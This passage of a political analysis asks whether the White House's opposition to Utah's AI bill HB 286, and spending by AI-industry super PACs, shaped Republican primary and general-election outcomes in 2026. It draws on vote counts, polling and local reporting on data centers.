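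Andrews's nickname for Graham shows how an opponent can use a candidate's ties to the AI industry against them, but Andrews's victory is weak evidence that the nickname worked. Republicans lost many races that November. The two main Republican super PACs for Senate and House races, listed by PaidForPolitics as SLF PAC and CLF, spent only 3% and 4% of their general-election money on winning candidates. Graham might well have lost even without support from AI groups.

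Public First also won and lost largely along party lines. It spent $600,000 opposing Republican Representative Gabe Evans in Colorado's 8th District, and Democrat Manny Rutinel beat him. In Alabama's 2nd District, it spent $960,000 helping Republican Rhett Marques win his primary, but he then lost to the Democratic incumbent (White, 2026, *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*). If the network's support for AI safeguards had decided these races, Marques should have won too. Voters in both districts were more likely responding to the parties, and many probably did not know the network's views on AI.

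### Whether HB 286 drew in money

Most of the important decisions about this spending came too early for the White House's opposition to HB 286 to have influenced them, either by alarming supporters of regulation or by encouraging the industry to defend Trump's position. Leading the Future launched six months before the memo, and Defending Our Values registered on November 25, 2025, according to Citation Needed. Andreessen and Horowitz each made a second gift of $12.5 million on February 11, 2026, the day before the memo's date. By February 13, two days before the memo became public, Axios was reporting on both networks' search for candidates and on Anthropic's support for Public First Action.

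Citation Needed lists about $5.5 million in contributions to Public First's committees between February 17 and 24, just after Axios reported the memo. But the network was supporting candidates in Texas and North Carolina, which both had primaries on March 3. Meta announced its new committees that same week in February, but began with Illinois and Texas, not Utah.

Utah has four of the 435 House seats, or about 1%, but received around 3% of the two networks' combined federal spending. The new district map probably explains this better than HB 286 does. The map gave Democrats a seat they could expect to win, so the primary there mattered, and it meant Maloy had to appeal to new voters. Stewart's history with Maloy helps explain the rest.

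None of the donors or strategists quoted in these accounts named HB 286 as a reason for spending. Stewart came closest to linking the Utah dispute to the money when he told the Deseret News that he was "disappointed" by the White House's move to prevent state-level regulation. But he said he had entered the debate because of his work on the House Intelligence Committee, where he had helped approve Project Maven, a military AI program, and had come to worry about the technology's risks. He was also encouraged that the administration had since asked for early access to test new models.

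The broader fight over federal preemption of state AI laws mattered to donors. Anthropic said that Public First Action opposed federal efforts "to freeze state progress without adequate federal safeguards," while Leading the Future wanted a federal framework. HB 286 was one part of that fight, and donors would probably have given about the same amounts if Fiefia had never introduced it.

### What the donors expected

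Both networks put most of their money into primaries, where fewer people vote and a large advertising campaign can overwhelm a candidate with little money. Sledge found that they spent $50.7 million on primaries. Al Olszewski told Wieder that he "got crushed" in a Republican primary in Montana, which he lost by 30 points after American Mission spent $877,000 helping his opponent.

By July, 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future had supported had won their primaries. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, explains that cryptocurrency companies' super PACs have produced similar records with a "back the winners" strategy. They spread small amounts across races that their candidates were always likely to win, which rewards friendly politicians and makes the committees look powerful. Leading the Future copied much of its structure from the main cryptocurrency network and shares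 a strategist with it, so its win rate is weak evidence of whether voters agreed with it.

As the general election approached, donors became more cautious. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Stan reported that Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly on safe seats, and finished with just over $20 million in the bank. Carson had planned for Public First to spend in 50 to 60 races, but by October 22 it had spent in only 14. That month, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

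Rick Claypool, of the watchdog group Public Citizen, told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much people disliked data centers and AI that threatened their jobs. Donors may have concluded that their support could embarrass a candidate. Another, more ordinary explanation is that a group that wants friends in both parties gains little from choosing sides in the races that decide control of Congress, and can still win favor by supporting candidates in safe seats.

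The donors' expectations also differed from voters' concerns. In Texas, American Mission promoted Republican Chris Gober as a "Trump conservative" and "MAGA warrior" in an ad that did not explicitly mention AI, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). Gober won, and the ad may have helped, but his victory does not show that Republicans there wanted lighter AI regulation.

Public First sometimes talked about AI directly. In February, an ad in northern New Jersey asked Representative Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, to oppose a bill that would stop states from protecting people against AI scams, according to Telecomlive's *Backed by Anthropic, a Super PAC begins an ad blitz*. The ad was meant to influence a vote in Congress, not an election. Both it and the Bores campaign were aimed at Democrats or their voters. To reach Republicans in Utah, where the White House had just opposed a Republican bill,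 the network relied on Trump's popularity.

### Tying the White House to Big Tech

Even if donors kept quiet about AI, their money might have hurt the White House by making its position look like a favor to the industry. Leading the Future and the White House both wanted to override state laws, and Fortune linked the network to Sacks at its launch. Elon Musk helped fund another group, Building America's Future, which bought ads in late 2025 supporting Trump's call for one national standard, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *Pro-Trump Group Wades Into GOP Battle Over AI Regulation*. The group claimed in its ad that the United States was losing the AI race to China, blamed "liberal states," and warned against leaving California's governor in charge. After the memo, an opponent could have replied that the White House was also stopping Republicans in Utah.

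Candidates attacked AI money, with mixed results. Blouin and Lyman made it a major theme and lost. Lasher rebuked both companies after winning. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reports that Fiefia attacked AI super PACs and "tech oligarch" money during his state Senate primary, which he won. These candidates differed from their opponents in many other ways, so the results don't show how much the attacks mattered.

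In Utah, the money also made it harder to blame the White House. The group allied with the administration on preemption spent its money on a Democrat who had voted to impeach Trump. Among Republicans, Maloy took the most criticism for AI money, although she had resisted the White House. Lyman used Maloy's support from an Anthropic-funded network to suggest that a technology company wanted to write its own regulations. Republican voters who distrusted Big Tech could therefore have turned against Maloy, who had defended Utah's right to regulate AI.

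Republican primary voters elsewhere did not seem to mind the industry's help, or did not notice it. In May, three months after the White House opposed HB 286, Axios' *OpenAI-linked PAC doubles down in Kentucky* (2026) reported that Leading the Future had done better in Republican primaries than in Democratic ones. The bill's supporters had expected Republican primary voters to be the angriest about the White House's opposition. Democrats had more to gain from attacking the connection in November, but Andrews's nickname for Graham was about data centers and Lasher's complaint was about the companies, so neither needed to mention Utah.

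## Election results in Utah and nationally in 2026

The closest thing to a public vote on HB 286 was the June 23, 2026 Republican primary in Utah's Senate District 18, between the bill's sponsor, Doug Fiefia, and Senator Daniel McCay, who was glad the bill had died. Fiefia won with 69.5% of the vote, 7,038 to 3,088, according to the state's *June 23, 2026 Primary Election Statewide Canvass* (2026). He won the seat in November, even though Republicans lost both houses of Congress and many seats in Utah's legislature. His victories show that a Republican could defy the White House on this bill and still win, but it is much harder to show that any Republican lost because of the White House's position.

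### Fiefia against McCay

Voters who followed the race could tell that Fiefia and McCay differed on AI. *Trump wants to stop states from regulating AI* (Riccardi, 2026) describes regulating the industry as a centerpiece of Fiefia's campaign. One voter raised the problem of going against Trump's administration, and Fiefia answered that defending the rights of states matters all the more when a fellow Republican is in power. He said he agreed with much of what Trump says about taxes, but not with this. McCay responded to the case for regulation by saying that fire, the wheel, cars and the internet had not ruined society, and that he was "very skeptical of anyone trying to scare society into regulations."

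The White House opposed Fiefia's bill but does not seem to have opposed his candidacy. Riccardi mentions no endorsement from Trump, and neither do two post-election articles, The Salt Lake Tribune's *Utah voters have felt ignored for years* (2026) and KSL's *How a data center helped topple one of Utah's most powerful lawmakers*. The primary is therefore a weaker test than it looks, because sponsoring a bill that Trump's staff dislikes is less dangerous for a Republican than having Trump tell voters to reject them.

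Utah is also one of the safer Republican states for disagreeing with the president. Trump has never won more than 60% of the vote there, according to Michigan Public's *As Republican Party looks to future without Trump in office* (2026), and the Republicans running for Congress in June were not using his name in their campaigns, though a super PAC used it on Celeste Maloy's behalf. Fiefia might have had a harder time in a state where Trump is more popular.

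Fiefia had already won nearly 59% of the vote at the party's convention, according to KSL's *2 sitting GOP lawmakers battle each other in Utah Senate primary*. The memo evidently did not turn most delegates against him, though they follow politics more closely than most voters and were more likely to have heard about it.

Only 10,126 people voted in the primary race, 96% of them in Salt Lake County. Turnout among the county's Republicans was 28.9%, versus 34.9% statewide, although the *June 23, 2026 Primary Election Statewide Canvass* gives no separate figure for District 18. People who vote in low-turnout primaries tend to be unusually attentive to politics, so if HB 286 could win votes in any race, it should have won them in this one.

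Money may have helped too. Taylor Morgan, a Utah public affairs consultant, told KSL that Fiefia had raised money, spent it well and worked harder than any state Senate candidate he had seen in a very long time, but he gave no figures. Encode's $10,000 donation, made before Fiefia introduced the bill, was not trivial in a race this size. It equaled about a dollar for every vote cast.

### Why Fiefia won

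McCay blamed the economy, telling The Salt Lake Tribune that voters were frustrated with incumbents because gas and groceries cost more under a president who had promised to bring prices down. He also said many of his constituents disliked a bill he had sponsored to provide about $1 billion in subsidies for a professional hockey project in downtown Salt Lake City, because it helped the city and not their district. Spencer Stokes, a veteran lobbyist, thought McCay had lost some conservatives by pushing to change the state flag.

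None of McCay, Stokes or Morgan gave AI as a reason for the result. Fiefia came closest, saying that protecting children "will always resonate with Utahns." But he listed protecting kids online third among the issues he heard about most, after affordability and "smart growth," and he attributed his victory to listening. Both candidates had reasons to favor their own explanations, since it is easier for a defeated senator to blame gas prices than his record, and a winner will naturally think his signature issue helped.

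"Protecting kids online" also covers much more than HB 286. Fiefia sponsored the companion chatbot bill, and in 2025 he passed a law that requires social media services to let users move their data to rivals, Broadband Breakfast reported. A parent who voted for him because of his work on technology might never have heard of safety plans for frontier models.

To win, McCay would have needed at least 1,976 of Fiefia's voters to choose him instead. So if HB 286 decided the race, at least 28% of Fiefia's voters would have backed McCay without the bill. That is possible, but it is a lot to attribute to a bill that three of the four people explaining the result did not mention.

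Other incumbents also lost that day in races that didn't involve an AI transparency bill. Senate President Stuart Adams received 34.1% of the vote against two challengers, only slightly better than McCay's 30.5% against one. Leah Murray, a political scientist at Weber State University, told KSL she saw a "real anti-incumbency wave." Morgan disagreed and thought McCay had simply faced a strong challenger. The congressional primaries partly support Morgan's view, since both Republican incumbents with challengers won. An anti-incumbent mood probably helped Fiefia, but it can't fully explain the result, particularly as he was a sitting legislator himself.

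The primary shows that one Republican in a Republican district could side against the White House on HB 286 and survive politically, even against an opponent who openly welcomed the bill's failure. That should reassure other Republican legislators who want to sponsor such bills, many of whom were avoiding the subject for fear of angering the White House. But the result does not show that the bill won Fiefia any votes or that the memo lost the White House any.

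### Other Republicans involved in the dispute

Several Utah Republicans who had taken a position on HB 286 or on federal preemption also faced voters in 2026:

| Republican | Position | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Doug Fiefia | Sponsored HB 286 | Won his primary with 69.5% and the general election with about 55% in preliminary results |
| Daniel McCay | Welcomed the death of HB 286 | Lost his primary to Fiefia |
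| Kirk Cullimore | Received the memo and objected to HB 286, but sponsored the chatbot bill HB 438 in the Senate | Lost to a Democrat in November |
| Celeste Maloy | Resisted federal preemption in Congress | Won her primary with 65.7% |

Both Republicans who had objected to HB 286 lost, and both who had disagreed with the White House won at least their primaries. But Cullimore's defeat probably had little to do with AI. KSL's *Cullimore concedes Utah Senate race to Democrat* reports that his opponent, Shana Anderson, decided to run mostly because of national politics and did not know at first that he was the Senate majority leader. Her complaints about his record concerned a law on public unions and a school voucher program. Cullimore blamed national sentiment that had "trickled down" to state races, though he agreed the legislature was partly responsible.

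Cullimore is also hard to classify because he sponsored the chatbot bill. His defeat is as much evidence against Republicans who sponsored child-safety bills as against those who agreed with the White House. Four politicians in one state are also too few to settle the question.

Fiefia's general election result is also hard to interpret. He led Democrat A. Dane Anderson by about 55% to 45% in the preliminary count, according to KSL's *From Tonga to Utah's Capitol*. That was a solid win in a very bad year for Utah Republicans, but his district may have been more Republican than those his colleagues lost. Judging whether he did better than expected would require comparing his vote with earlier results in the same precincts. After the election he named affordability, parental rights and growth among his priorities, and KSL described protecting children online as particularly important to him.

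Whatever caused these results, they changed who will decide on the next AI bill. KSL reported that Cullimore, to whom the White House had sent its memo, had been widely seen as the frontrunner to succeed Adams as Senate president. Instead, he and McCay are both leaving the Senate, and Fiefia, the sponsor of HB 286, is joining it. Utah legislators also still want to regulate AI. *It’s too late for the midterms, but Utah lawmakers want AI out* (Rikard-Bell, 2026) reported that by August they were planning rules for 2027 on its use in election campaigns. However, Republicans kept their supermajority in the Senate, so a new version of HB 286 would still depend on Fiefia's Republican colleagues.

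### Why Republicans lost in November

Democrats won the US House and Senate on November 3. Three days later, KSL reported that Democrats and two unaffiliated candidates were on course to unseat 13 Republican legislators in Utah, and that Republicans were likely to lose their supermajority in the state House for the first time in decades. When officials certified Utah's results on November 23, KPCW's *Election results certified for Utah blue wave* (2026) described them as the state-level effects of a national wave.

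The largest source on voters' motives is the AP Voter Poll, which surveyed about 80,000 voters in all 50 states, according to PBS News' *How key demographic groups voted in the 2026 midterms* (2026). Its main findings were that most voters appeared exhausted and exasperated by Trump, in the words of PBS News' *How Trump and Republicans lost the 2026 midterm elections* (2026), and were concerned about gas and grocery prices. Young voters also seemed to be moving away from the Republicans, according to WGAU's *How America voted in the 2026 midterms* (2026).

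In a mid-October AP-NORC poll, a strong majority of voters thought Trump was falling short at home and abroad (PBS News, *Frustrated with Trump, voters overwhelmingly want change, AP-NORC poll finds*, 2026). The president's party loses House seats in almost every midterm election. With an unpopular president, a war and high prices, Republicans would have expected heavy losses even if the White House had supported every state AI bill.

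Asking voters for their most important issue can undercount concern about AI. Someone who has lost work to AI, or whose electricity bill has gone up because of a data center, would probably say "the economy." A parent whose main worry was chatbots would have little reason to choose the economy or the state of democracy, the top two issues on the AP's list, so the poll probably understates economic worries about AI more than worries about its effects on children.

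AI may even have been one of the Republicans' better issues. In a September poll by The New York Times and Siena, voters trusted Republicans slightly more than Democrats to handle AI, which Rothschild (2026), in *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*, called the only silver lining for the party. Rasmussen Reports concluded that same month that the issue favored Democrats, so any Republican advantage was small. Most adults disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, but many of them may not have trusted Democrats more than Republicans on the issue, and so would have had little reason to switch parties over it.

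### Data centers, electricity bills and jobs

The AI issue that helped to defeat some Republicans in Utah was a data center. The Stratos Project, which the investor Kevin O'Leary proposed for Box Elder County, would eventually use more than 7.5 gigawatts of power, twice the state's peak consumption, according to KSL's *New poll shows Utahns have soured on Box Elder data center*. Adams chaired the state authority that cleared the way for the project and limited its taxes. He then became the first sitting Senate president or House speaker in modern Utah history to lose a primary. Two county commissioners who had voted for the project also lost. One of its opponents told KSL that everybody involved with the data center had been defeated.

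Even in Adams's race, analysts saw the data center as the last of several grievances. Adams had faced earlier controversies, and voters were annoyed with the legislature over redistricting and public unions. Mason Hughes, a consultant whose firm knocked on doors for the winning challenger, told The Salt Lake Tribune that voters came to see Adams as corrupt after news of the data center broke. They were reacting to how officials had approved the project as well as to what it would do.

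The poll that KSL reported was the same May survey in which half of Utah's Republicans felt positive about AI. In it, 53% of voters opposed the Stratos Project and 30% supported it. Republicans favored the project, 45% to 36%, but 60% of them said the economic benefits of new data centers did not outweigh the strain on the state's water and energy. Some Republicans evidently like AI but object to new data centers.

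Nationally, opposition to data centers was tied to the cost of living. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* says that many people link data centers to higher electricity bills and that candidates combined the two in a single complaint. It also connects the anger to fears of AI taking jobs. Shortly before the election, EconoTimes reported that 72% of people in one poll opposed an AI data center in their community.

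A voter angry about a data center could reasonably have blamed Trump. He kept defending data centers while politicians in both parties were avoiding them, according to PBS News' *Data center controversies have transformed midterms*. He said he would "absolutely want" a large one if he were a mayor or governor, although he admitted that the industry needed "a little public relations help."

But that voter would not have been objecting to the White House's stance on state AI laws. In its March framework, the White House said states should keep the power to decide where data centers go. State and county officials made the decisions that angered people in Box Elder County, and no one in Washington had stopped Utah from blocking the project. Data centers show that an AI issue can end a Republican's career when it affects people's water, bills and land, but that is not evidence that a disclosure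 law for chatbot companies could do the same. Of the three winning challengers The Salt Lake Tribune interviewed after the June primaries, only Fiefia mentioned protecting children.

### What evidence would link a loss to the White House

The White House's position probably had too small an effect to see in ordinary election results. Suppose that 20% of a district's Republican voters knew that the White House opposed state AI laws, and that 5% of them stayed home because of it. The Republican candidate would lose 1% of the party's usual vote. In an evenly divided district, this would change the margin by about half a percentage point, enough to decide only the closest races. Both assumptions are generous, because few voters followed the policy.

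To find an effect of that size, pollsters would have to interview people who voted for Trump in 2024 but did not vote Republican in 2026, including those who did not vote. They would need to ask people for their reasons in their own words before mentioning AI, then ask what they knew about the White House's position. In a survey as large as the AP's, even if only 1% of voters named an issue, pollsters would have about 800 people to study. If those people talked about jobs or data centers, their votes would not be evidence of a backlash over child safety.

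Researchers could also compare Republican candidates, starting with the 50 or so state legislators who wrote to Trump in March. If those on the ballot did better than similar Republicans in districts with similar voting histories, that would suggest that opposing the White House helped, although legislators who feel safe enough to criticize a president may have been more popular to begin with.

Utah's election results are of limited use for comparing how supporters and opponents of these bills fared. The House never held a final vote on HB 286, so there is no list of members who supported or opposed it. The Senate did vote on the chatbot bill, but only 27 senators voted and not all of them face reelection, so a few unusual races could determine the result of the comparison.

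Timing also doesn't help isolate the memo's effect. The war with Iran began within weeks of the memo, and fuel prices rose soon afterward. Gas prices would explain a fall in Republican support that spring, even among parents in Utah, much more easily than the memo would.
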